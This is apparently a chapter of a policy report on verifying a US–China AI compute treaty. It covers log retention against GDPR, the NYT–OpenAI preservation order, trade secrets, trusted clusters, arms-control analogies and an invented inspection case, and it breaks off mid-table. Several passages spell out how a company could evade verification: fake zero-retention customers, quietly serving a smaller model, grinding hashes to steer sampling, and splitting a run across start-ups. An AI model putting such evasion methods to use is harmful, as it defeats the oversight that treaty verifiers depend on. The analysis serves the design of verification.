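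Many checks don't need any of this.

| What the verifier checks | What the check needs | Whose data it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anybody altered the log | Hashes | Nobody's, if each hash includes a secret random number |
| How much the company used its cluster | Token totals and chip-hours | Nobody's |
| Which weights were running | A hash of the weights | Nobody's |
| Whether a person approved an action | The log entry, with a code for the name | Staff, indirectly |
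| Whether the declared model wrote an answer | The prompt and the answer | Users and the people they mention |
| What the company used the model for | A sample of outputs, perhaps with prompts | Users and the people they mention |
| Whether a training segment matches its declaration | All the training data for that segment | Anyone the data describes |

The example company's 216 billion tokens a day make 720 million answers at 300 tokens each. To check them, the verifier might need to read a random sample of only 300. But the company can't know in advance which answers the verifier will pick, so it has to store all 720 million with their prompts unless the treaty provides some other arrangement.

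### Laws and contracts that require deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the record-keeping that traceability depends on. Its data minimisation rule allows a company to process only the personal data that its purpose requires. Its storage limitation rule requires the company to delete the data once it has achieved that purpose, and people can often demand erasure sooner. Data-protection law overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs where the two conflict.

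Legislators can settle part of this conflict by making retention compulsory, because the GDPR lets a company refuse an erasure request when EU or national law obliges it to keep the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, cites anti-money-laundering laws as an example in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). These laws require firms to keep identity and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. Article 23 of the GDPR also allows legislators to restrict people's rights if the restriction is proportionate, strictly defined in law and necessary in a democratic society.

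A treaty between the United States and China would not be EU law, so an American company with European users would need the EU to pass a matching law, or it would have to leave Europeans' conversations out of the log. If those conversations were left out, a company could hide forbidden work by labeling it as European traffic. The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data outside Europe, so showing a European's prompts to a Chinese inspector would need its own legal basis.

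OpenAI never logs prompts or answers for business customers with zero-retention agreements, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), and Baker and colleagues point out that Anthropic offers a similar option. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such terms, but a verifier can't re-execute an answer that wasn't stored. If the example company routed a tenth of its output through an invented customer with a zero-retention contract, it could produce the 5 trillion tokens of synthetic data from the earlier example in under eight months. The verifier would see the token totals but have no text to examine.

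### Erasing an entry from a log that nobody can change

A hash in an append-only log can't be removed, so deleting the conversation it was computed from may not count as erasure. The EDPB's guidelines, adopted in July 2026, address this problem for blockchains, which are shared logs copied by many parties so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. A treaty's transparency logs would raise much the same questions.

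The EDPB considers a hash of personal data to be personal data. Since anyone can test guesses against a plain hash, the EDPB describes mixing in a secret key or a long random number, called a salt, and storing it outside the log. If the company later deletes both the conversation and the key or salt, nobody should be able to link the remaining hash to a person, unless the key or salt has leaked or somebody breaks the hashing method.

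It isn't entirely clear whether that is good enough. One passage of the guidelines lists keyed hashes among the better ways to record that data exists, but another advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain at all, because erasure requests are then so hard to satisfy. The EDPB accepts that a company can respond to such a request by making the entry anonymous, but it doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for not complying.

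It expresses more confidence in perfectly hiding commitments. Such a commitment is a number that fits every possible message equally well, so once the company deletes the message and the random value used with it, no amount of computing can recover the original. The drawback for a treaty is that a commitment that hides the message perfectly cannot also rule out substitution. A party with enough computing power, which a state might one day have, could find a second message that fits and present it as the original.

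Erasure also weakens the evidence. The other entries in a hash tree can still be verified, because the erased entry's hash stays in place, but nobody can read the erased entry itself. Suppose an undeclared model wrote 1 per cent of the answers, and the company erased exactly those and claimed that users had asked it to. A sample of 300 would contain about three entries that nobody could read and none that was visibly false. The verifier could demand proof of each request, but that would identify people who had asked to be forgotten. It would be better for the verifier to choose its sample before any deletions take effect.

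For training data, the effect of deleting a document depends on how the verifier compares results. A document of 1,000 tokens is one ten-millionth of a segment, far too little to push an honest repeat of the segment outside a numerical tolerance. If the two sides rely on exact replication instead, the repeat will diverge at the step that used the document.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

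In a New York copyright case, a court made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have removed within 30 days after users deleted them. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company, partly because they claim that people use ChatGPT to get copies of their articles, and they feared that evidence was disappearing.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its chat logs. In January 2025 she asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so, and on 13 May she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. It covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions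 of ChatGPT and most businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, but not enterprise, university or zero-retention customers.

The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to avoid paying for news were more likely to delete their chats to "cover their tracks", which would make the surviving chats a biased sample. OpenAI replied that the publishers had no evidence for this, that they could sample the tens of billions of conversations it already held, and that compliance would take months of engineering and break its promises to users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the preservation order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright. The publishers' argument would be stronger coming from a treaty verifier,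 because the inspected party itself would be deleting the records.

The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, when the two sides reached an agreement. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also continue to preserve chats from accounts linked to a list of websites named by the publishers. The order gives no reason for the European exception, but the GDPR or a similar law applies in all of those places. OpenAI may therefore still hold a conversation that a user deleted in June 2025, though it said that only a small, audited legal and security team could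 open the stored chats.

The publishers and OpenAI also disagreed over how many conversations the publishers could see. The publishers asked for 120 million but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search those 20 million and hand over only the ones that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this proposal, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026, as Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. OpenAI had to produce the whole sample with personal identifiers removed.

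In its brief against that order, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99 per cent of the chats had nothing to do with their claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations in 20 million. The judges thought the unrelated ones mattered too, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' work. Stein called the users' privacy interests sincere but considered them adequately protected by the size of the sample, the removal of identifiers and a court order restricting how the parties use the material. He also noted that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. A treaty verifier would also need the unrelated conversations, because a company that selects which records to hand over can leave out the incriminating ones.

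Removing identifiers also caused a dispute. The publishers claim that OpenAI replaced conversation identifiers with hashes and made billions of redactions, which hid the names of news outlets and reporters and made the sample hard to search (summarized in Particle.news, *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*). In July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI, also accusing it of deleting logs and concealing its tools for searching them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied breaking the preservation order or misrepresenting what it could search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). In early November the court had yet to rule on summary judgment (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

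The names and identifiers that make a conversation sensitive are often also what an investigator searches for. Treaty drafters would therefore need to agree on the redaction software in advance and let both sides test it. Otherwise, either side could accuse the other of using redaction to hide evidence.

### Storing less, or storing it more safely

The disks themselves are cheap. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds something like 0.01 per cent to the cost of inference. They take a 2-terabyte drive costing $90, charge one-twelfth of its price to each month of storage, and compare that with the cost of running a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented H100:

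$3.75 × 10⁻¹² to store a byte for a month ÷ $1.96 × 10⁻⁸ to process it ≈ 0.02 per cent.

The example company's figures give about the same ratio: storing six months of output costs $3,100 a month, while the chips cost $14.4 million a month. Neither calculation includes the expense of rebuilding a system designed to delete data, which OpenAI complained of in court. Even so, the main problem with retention is that a thief could steal, an employee could read or a court could demand any stored conversation.

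Baker and colleagues list five ways to reduce that exposure, all of which concern storage by the inspected party. They rely on Confidential Computing and trusted clusters to control what the verifier sees.

Customers with only small amounts of data could be exempt. They would tell the verifier that their use complied, and nobody would have to store their prompts. Hiding a large violation this way would require an impractical number of customers to collude, and the verifier would check the identities of a few to make sure that they were small. The exemption works least well for compute accounting, because a small customer may not notice that a somewhat smaller model is answering. If all the example company's customers were exempt and it served them a model with 150 billion parameters instead of the declared 200 billion, it would save a quarter of its chip time. Over 90 days that is 5.4 million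 chip-hours, enough for 7.8e24 FLOP of training, or more than three quarters of the treaty's threshold.

Larger customers could keep their own logs and produce them on request. The bank needs a log anyway, and zero-retention contracts could survive because the AI company would still store none of the text. Re-execution would then depend on the customers. A hash handed over by the company at the time would reveal whether a customer had altered an entry, but it couldn't replace a lost one. A customer secretly working with the company could lose entries on purpose.

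Companies could also keep everything for only a short time, perhaps days, especially when the checks have found no discrepancies. Cutting the period from six months to a week would shrink the example company's store from about 130 billion answers to 5 billion. Re-execution would work almost as well if the verifier drew its sample every day, but later investigations would be much harder. If a whistleblower reported in June that the company had used an undeclared model in January, no answers from January would be left to test.

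Encrypting the data and keeping it in a guarded building in the data owner's country makes theft harder and avoids some of the problems with sending data abroad. But it doesn't reduce the amount stored, and the EDPB still treats encrypted personal data as personal data. The verifier would also need a trusted cluster in every country that held a store, to run its checks on answers there. Whoever held the decryption key could destroy the evidence for all those checks at once by deleting the key.

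Keeping only a random sample would reduce exposure the most. If the example company kept one answer in a million, it would store 720 a day. But it is hard to make sure the sample is really random. The company could be required to keep only records whose hashes fall within a certain range, but Baker and colleagues point out that it could make tiny, meaningless changes to a record until its hash fell inside or outside that range, as it preferred. Exact replication would catch the larger changes but perhaps not all of them. They think it more feasible for the company to supply hashes of everything and for the verifier to choose blindly which records the company must keep. The company should not learn the choices while it is still running the work, because it could then change what it runs in response.

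A sample of 720 answers would almost certainly include one from an undeclared model that wrote 1 per cent of the day's output. If the model wrote only one answer in 10,000, the chance would be 7 per cent. Sampling therefore works for the large-scale violations that Baker and colleagues set out to detect, but it works poorly for rare ones.

Combining these measures looks more promising than using any one alone. Suppose the company kept everything for a week, the verifier chose 720 entries a day, and the largest customers held their own logs. A user's deleted conversation would then nearly always disappear within the 30 days that OpenAI already promises, and a given answer would have a one-in-a-million chance of staying in the sample. The verifier would give up almost all evidence about the past, so it would have to notice violations within days.

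### Surveillance

If a treaty made every AI company store its users' conversations, a government could search them for dissidents or journalists' sources. A ChatGPT user named Hunt raised this fear about the New York order. Judge Wang answered that "the judiciary is not a law enforcement agency", according to a repost of a news report, *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users*. In the same report, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said it was "only a matter of time" before police and private litigants asked OpenAI for people's chat histories.

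Wang's answer is reasonable for a court preserving evidence for one lawsuit, but it would be less reassuring under a treaty, because the governments that write the retention rule also run police forces and intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that unrestrained verification could centralise information and power. They would limit verification to large-scale computing, have both sides vet the monitoring devices, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Ideally, each test would return only a yes or a no. But a state that could write its own tests could still check whether one person after another appears in the log, so both sides would have to approve every test and cap how many the verifier can run.

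These safeguards mostly protect users from the foreign verifier. The company's own government has jurisdiction over the building, the staff and the keys, so it can read the logs the treaty requires without going through the treaty's procedures. The other state has little reason to object, and it may want the same power at home. A law that bars officials from using the logs for anything except verification would help where independent courts enforce it.

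A determined government can order a company to start recording conversations whether or not there is a treaty. A treaty would add a stock of past conversations, from before anybody was under suspicion. Short retention and sampling can protect users because they leave very little to seize, whereas encryption can't protect the stock from a government that can compel the company to hand over the key.

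## The cost to trade secrets and state secrets

A rival who saw the records that expose users would also learn how the company builds its models and what its government does with them. The company and the government would probably resist this disclosure harder than the loss of users' privacy, because they would be giving up an advantage of their own.

### What a full record would give a rival

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | What protects it now | Rough size |
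|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model without paying to train it | Trade-secret law, security measures | 400 gigabytes |
| Training methods | Get better models from the same chips | Trade-secret law | Megabytes of code, or a sentence for the main idea |
| Data mixture | Collect the same kinds of data in the same proportions | Trade-secret law | A few hundred bytes |
| Pace of experiments | Predict the next model and time its own release | Mostly silence | One number a week |
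| Chip shortages and failures | Judge how fast a state could expand its computing in a crisis | Mostly silence | One number a week |
| Military workloads | Learn which data centres would matter in a war | Laws on classified information | One yes or no per cluster |

According to *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), American law generally treats information as a trade secret if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret and it has economic value because the public doesn't know it. Weights, training code and data mixtures usually fit that description. The pace of experiments might fit it too, but the law forbids only improper ways of getting a secret, so a rival can legally work out the pace from job advertisements, published papers and satellite images.

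Even the stronger protections work mainly within a country's own borders. A court can punish an engineer who sells a model's weights or an official who leaks a military secret, but it can do little to the foreign government that receives them.

Baker and colleagues consider it far more sensitive for a company to declare how it uses its chips than which chips it owns, because declarations of use contain the weights and algorithms. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

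### How domestic law handles the conflict

European law lets officials see a company's secrets but restricts how they use them. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. They may request only strictly necessary data, and they must delete it once they no longer need it. The same rule covers the technical documentation that model providers give the AI Office.

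A treaty verifier might need the data again if a dispute arose years later, so the deletion rule would have to change. Article 78 also lets European authorities share confidential information with regulators in other countries if an agreement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. A treaty could use that provision as a legal starting point, although a rival's guarantee is hard to enforce once its inspectors have returned home.

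California's law AB 2013 instead requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, much like the EU's public summary. The summary covers 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection and any use of synthetic data. xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), which makes the Grok chatbot, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument in its legal complaint that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

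Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes xAI's three arguments against a California law. xAI claims that forcing it to reveal trade secrets destroys its property, that forcing it to describe its data violates its freedom of speech, and that the law is too vague. California replies that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

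In the latest ruling, on 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's law for xAI while the case continues. *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026), although one asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision as of 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The duty to publish remains in force, and no court has finally decided the constitutional questions.

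On 9 November, the same court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but blocked rules on supply-chain emissions and climate-related financial risks (Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026)). The decision suggests where the limit might lie. A list of training data sources seems closer to the rules the court allowed, since it describes what the company itself did.

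OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries without suing. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers. Sokhansanj argues that if California accepts summaries this general, xAI will struggle to show that complying exposes any of its secrets. But summaries this general would also give a treaty verifier almost nothing to test. xAI counters that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the name of one unusual dataset could help a competitor.

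A treaty could avoid part of this dispute by sending declarations to a verifier instead of publishing them. California's SB 53, another AI disclosure law, already lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. A treaty that covered only future models would also be easier to defend, because a property claim depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013, by contrast, applies to models released as far back as 2022. The free-speech argument is a wider threat, because a broad ruling for xAI could weaken other American laws that compel disclosure, including any that Congress passed to carry out a treaty.

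### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

Rival states have no court that could punish an inspector for misusing what he sees. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. A state could dispel fears that it is cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, so those fears alone don't explain why agreements are rare. But the inspectors would also learn where the state is weak.

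In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other monitors it. A deal first has to meet a transparency requirement, which means that cheating must be likely enough to be discovered that it doesn't pay. If we leave out the model's discount for future benefits, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the deal's benefit, which the cheat stands to lose. G is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from discovery, including discovery after the effort succeeds, when the new weapons become obvious. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

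The faster a state can cheat, the larger the share of attempts its rival's monitoring has to catch. With invented values of S = 20, G = 100, k = 2 and λ = 0.1, monitoring has to catch at least a third of attempts. If λ doubles to 0.2, it has to catch 87.5 per cent.

The deal also has to meet a security requirement. As monitoring becomes more intrusive, the monitoring state learns more that would help it in a war or an arms race, until it would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. Suppose it reaches that point when monitoring can catch 60 per cent of attempts. Any detection rate between a third and 60 per cent would then satisfy both states in the slower case, but no rate would in the faster one.

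In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state would allow more monitoring until its rival was satisfied. Technology that separates evidence of compliance from other secrets could therefore make possible agreements that states would otherwise reject.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to keep Germany in check. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons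 that each side could monitor from outside.

These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries, though that figure doesn't show how much of that arming the trade-off caused. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy mainly because the inspections that would reassure them are too dangerous for the other side to accept.

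### The trade-off in a data centre

The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to look at. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares fixed missiles with biological weapons. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may be full of commercial secrets. War on the Rocks applies this argument to AI.

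Inspectors can find an AI cluster more easily than a biological laboratory, but the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. A monitor who checks whether a training run stayed below the treaty's threshold might also learn how quickly the state can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings do military work.

The War on the Rocks article therefore proposes "filterability" as a design requirement. The inspected party should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed, instead of relying on a promise to ignore everything else. The article also warns that harmless-looking totals can reveal a lot when combined with other data.

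Suppose the company in the example reports its busy chip-hours every day. Its 10,000 chips can work at most 240,000 hours a day, and it usually reports 230,000. If the figure drops to 205,000 for three weeks, about 1,000 chips have probably stopped working. A rival who also has customs records could see when replacements arrived and estimate how long the cluster would last without new supplies. Small bursts of activity before each large run would show how often the company experiments.

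If the company reported one total every 90 days, it would hide the dip, but a forbidden run takes only 35 days and could end nearly two months before the verifier saw the figures. A better option is to withhold the daily readings from the verifier and release only one answer, such as whether the unexplained share stayed below the agreed limit.

Stored data poses a longer-lasting risk. The verifier's government could keep a detailed power record from 2027 and analyse it again in 2032 with better AI, which might reveal the size of models that nobody could identify at the time. Secrets such as a chip shortage in 2027 probably won't matter much by then, but the location of a military cluster could still matter a great deal. A promise to delete the data gives the company little protection, because it can't check that no copy survives.

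### A room where much goes in and little comes out

The technical solution is to give the verifier's computers access to everything while showing its staff almost nothing. Baker and colleagues describe a trusted cluster that both sides guard. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips, so it can trust the results. The company controls the outer room and everything that leaves it. It can block radio signals with a metal enclosure, supervise the operators, and search them for storage devices on the way out. It would also have to keep or destroy the drives afterwards, because a single drive could hold the whole model.

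The company loads its weights, code and data into the cluster. The cluster runs the agreed tests, and only the results come out. If every result is a yes or a no, it carries at most one bit of information:

1,000 results × 1 bit = 1,000 bits = 125 bytes.

The example model has 200 billion weights, which take up 400 gigabytes, or 3.2 trillion bits. If a dishonest verifier smuggled out weight data in place of 1,000 one-bit results a day, getting all the weights would take almost 9 million years. The first day would yield about 62 weights, which are useless on their own.

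The limit holds only if nothing else about the results can carry a message. If the cluster can release each result at any second within an hour, the choice of second carries almost 12 more bits, and 1,000 results could carry about 1.6 kilobytes. The cluster should therefore release results at fixed times and in a fixed format.

A cap on the number of bits protects a single valuable fact much less well than a large body of data. One bit is enough to reveal whether a cluster runs military work. Seven yes-or-no questions can reveal computer code's share of the training data to the nearest per cent, starting with whether it is more than half. A hundred and twenty-five bytes can hold a sentence of about 20 words, which might be all a skilled engineer needs to reproduce a training method that took the company a year to find.

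Control over the verifier's questions protects short facts. An honest company should pass nearly every compliance test, so the verifier learns little from the results that it didn't expect. If each test has a 99.9 per cent chance of a pass, 1,000 results carry only about 11 bits of information on average. The answer to a question about the data mixture is much harder to predict, which is a sign that the verifier is seeking information beyond compliance. Baker and colleagues point out that a company that knows the tests can work out some of the expected results and check that no other information is leaving.

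A company that knows the tests can also prepare for them. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the company approves a program that limits what any test can do. For example, the program might let secret tests run the model but not read individual weights. Tests that follow a fixed program are easier to contain than an investigation by people, who would read the company's material to choose their next question and remember some of it afterward. An AI agent could investigate inside the cluster instead, but both sides would have to trust the agent.

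Nobody is known to have built a trusted cluster for a treaty, and the alternatives are also unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 taxonomy, describes Confidential Computing as better suited to limited checks on one chip than to certifying a full frontier training run, at least until it works across whole clusters. Zero-knowledge proofs of training would reveal even less but are far too slow. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway to supply the evidence that a trusted cluster would analyse. The gateway would record a data centre's traffic for later checks in a way that both sides can trust, but the design is only schematic.

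### What chemical inspectors were allowed to see

Arms control has dealt with commercial secrets before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers factories that make pesticides and medicines as well as military sites. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state can protect its secrets through managed access, which allows it to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking whether banned or controlled chemicals are present, so that inspectors don't learn the recipe for a product. If it keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to prove compliance in another way.

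The convention's Confidentiality Annex governs what happens to the information afterwards. Inspectors may seek only what they need, and the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. But the annex exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company whose formula was leaked would have no claim against it.

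The system has worked well for declared sites. Inspectors have visited thousands of industrial plants, and by July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. It has been much worse at finding what states did not declare. OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force dropped sarin in 2017, four years after Syria joined the convention. Challenge inspections were meant to deal with hidden activity, but no state appears to have requested one, so managed access has never been tested in the situation its drafters designed it for.

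United States law also allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to take samples abroad for analysis. If an AI treaty had similar exceptions, inspectors would probably lose access to the military clusters that worry a rival most.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Verifying a nuclear warhead is closer to the problem of verifying model weights. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the design is among the owner's most valuable secrets. Past treaties limited missiles and bombers instead because there was no reliable way to verify warheads, according to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019).

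The first solution was an information barrier, a sealed system in which a detector measures the object and a computer shows only a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment between 1996 and 2002, but never used it under an agreement. Each side had reason to distrust the equipment. Its owner could have programmed it to show green for a fake, and its builder could have hidden a memory in it to save the measurements. The parts of a modern digital chip are too small for a complete physical inspection, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026). AI chips in a trusted cluster would raise the same doubts, so the company controls what leaves the cluster instead of relying on the chips to keep its secrets.

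Choosing what the box should check was also difficult, because the properties that distinguish a warhead, such as the mass of its plutonium, may be secret. Many researchers have therefore preferred to compare the object with a reference warhead, called a template.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a comparison that never records the secret. *ZKPs* (2020), a review of zero-knowledge methods, describes a version in which the owner prepares films that already carry a negative image of the warhead and seals them in boxes. Radiation then passes through the object and adds a positive image to the film. If the two images match, the film comes out a uniform grey and reveals nothing about the design. An owner with a fake could prepare a separate film for it, so the inspector decides at random which film goes behind the template and which behind the object. The fake has a 50 per cent chance of passing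 once and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten times.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated the principle using neutrons and detectors without electronics. The 2019 system hides the object behind a filter of unknown composition, so inspectors can learn at most the combined mass and isotopes of the object and filter. With 1 to 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in the filter, they could infer nothing useful. The 2026 experiment distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted uranium fake without revealing anything else about its isotopes, although the test objects had much simpler shapes than a real warhead.

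All these comparisons fail if the template is fake, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out. An AI verifier has the same problem with hashes, which can't show that the company used the model it committed to.

The warhead experiments support the view that engineers can check compliance without exposing a much larger secret, as does the arithmetic of the trusted cluster, at least for weights. But laboratories tested the warhead methods on objects that no state was using its full resources to disguise. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* notes that, after decades of research, no state has yet tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an arms control agreement with another party. War on the Rocks likewise calls it conjecture that AI monitoring could check compliance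 without exposing other secrets when the other party is a hostile state.

Governments could run a realistic trial without a treaty or a valuable model. Each could put a dummy model and a few invented secrets into a trusted cluster and let the other's specialists try to extract them. Baker and colleagues recommend attacks of this kind on verification proposals and suggest that intelligence agencies take part. But the agencies might save their best methods for a real cluster, so a trial in which no secrets leaked would still leave some doubt.

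## How an inspectorate would turn records into a finding

Even a trusted cluster that leaks nothing gives the verifier only test results, so someone still has to decide what a failed test means, ask the other side to explain it, and say whether a state has broken the treaty. A proposal in War on the Rocks would give that job to a technical secretariat that the two governments run jointly. Each country's law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. The secretariat would receive a narrow part of those records, compare it with chip inventories, and ask for managed access if something looked wrong.

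### One case from declaration to referral

The following invented case applies the example rule, with its threshold of 1e25 FLOP. Day 0 is the day the company starts its declared run.

| Day | Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | Advance declaration | The company, through its government | It declares a run of 1.2e25 FLOP on its own 10,000 chips |
| 0 to 35 | Commitments | The company and the witnesses | The company sends a new hash-tree root every 50 minutes, and the witnesses sign it |
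| 90 | Comparison | The secretariat | It sets the declared uses of every registered cluster against what the chips could have done |
| 95 | Discrepancy | The secretariat | Four clusters each have 2.9 million unexplained chip-hours |
| 96 | Request for clarification | The secretariat asks the government, which asks the owners | The government has ten days to reply |
| 115 | Focused inspection | Inspectors, with escorts from the government | They examine the clusters whose owners gave weak answers |
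| 140 | Finding | The secretariat | It reports what happened and how sure it is |
| 150 | Referral | The two governments | They decide whether it was a breach and what follows |

The company owns one of the four clusters, and a cloud provider owns the other three. Each gap amounts to 4.2e24 FLOP, so no cluster could have broken the rule alone, but the four together could have performed 1.7e25 FLOP.

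The company replies that a cooling failure left its cluster idle for 12 days. The power meter readings support this, because the chips drew only idle power during those days. The provider's three clusters drew full power. The provider says that it rented each one to a different start-up for 12 days, and that none of the start-ups came near the threshold.

That answer is true, but the three rentals add up to 1.25e25 FLOP. The inspectors ask for the provider's storage records, which list the hash of every large file that customers loaded or saved. The second start-up began by loading the last checkpoint that the first had saved, and the third began with the second's final checkpoint, so the three jobs were one training run. To confirm this, the inspectors repeat a segment from each job on a trusted cluster. They also find the hash of the final checkpoint in the company's usage log, so they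 know who ended up with the model. If the company had fine-tuned the model first, the inspectors would have had to compare the weights instead.

If the start-ups trained from day 40 to day 76, the company has had the model for two months by the time the secretariat reports. War on the Rocks treats the timing of detection as part of the design problem, since a warning that comes too late is of little use. With monthly accounts, the secretariat could have asked its first question on day 60, 16 days before the run finished. By then the hidden run would have used 6.9e24 FLOP, which is under the threshold but over the 5e24 margin that Baker and colleagues' approach would suggest.

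### Who answers for the breach

The treaty binds states, and national law binds companies, so the same finding has different consequences for each of them.

The company trained a model that it should have declared. Its government can fine it or prosecute its managers, as it could for any other breach of national law. If the law only required the provider to keep records, it did its duty, and inspectors used those records to solve the case. If the law also required it to look for customers who pass checkpoints to one another, it failed. Drafters would have reason to impose the second duty, because only the provider can see all three jobs while they are running. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier enforcing a rule on training alone doesn't have to check every claim about other uses. It needs to know how much compute went into developing models, and cloud providers could supply that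 by classifying their customers' work, provided that somebody verifies the classification. Verification is needed because providers have a commercial reason to classify work in their customers' favor.

The government owes the other state an answer even if no official knew about the run. Its conduct after the finding is better evidence of its intentions than the run itself. It has arguably corrected the breach if it punishes the company and places the model under monitoring. Blocking the inspection creates a second problem, since a treaty can define refusal to cooperate as a violation. Baker and colleagues add that the verifier could presume a refusing party has something to hide, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

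Training records can't show whether the government ordered the run, because the hashes would be the same if the company had acted alone. Evidence of an order would have to come from a whistleblower, an interview or an intelligence agency.

Blame is even harder to assign when the computing crosses a border. If the third start-up had rented its cluster in a country outside the treaty, the secretariat would have seen only 8.4e24 FLOP and might never have opened a case. War on the Rocks treats a run split across firms or jurisdictions as a problem of accounting and attribution, and accepts that a real regime would need other states that host chips to cooperate.

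A jointly run secretariat is weak at the last two steps because half of its governors answer to the accused state, which can therefore block any finding that needs a majority. It would be safer for the staff to report the facts and any dissent to both governments without a vote. The governments would then apply a definition of a significant breach and a list of consequences that they had agreed on before anyone was under suspicion.

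### Why consultation comes before accusation

Most findings would be less clear than this one. Suppose the secretariat tests 1,000 companies, of which 5 per cent are cheating, and the test flags 90 per cent of the cheats and 2 per cent of the honest companies.

| | Companies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 50 | 45 |
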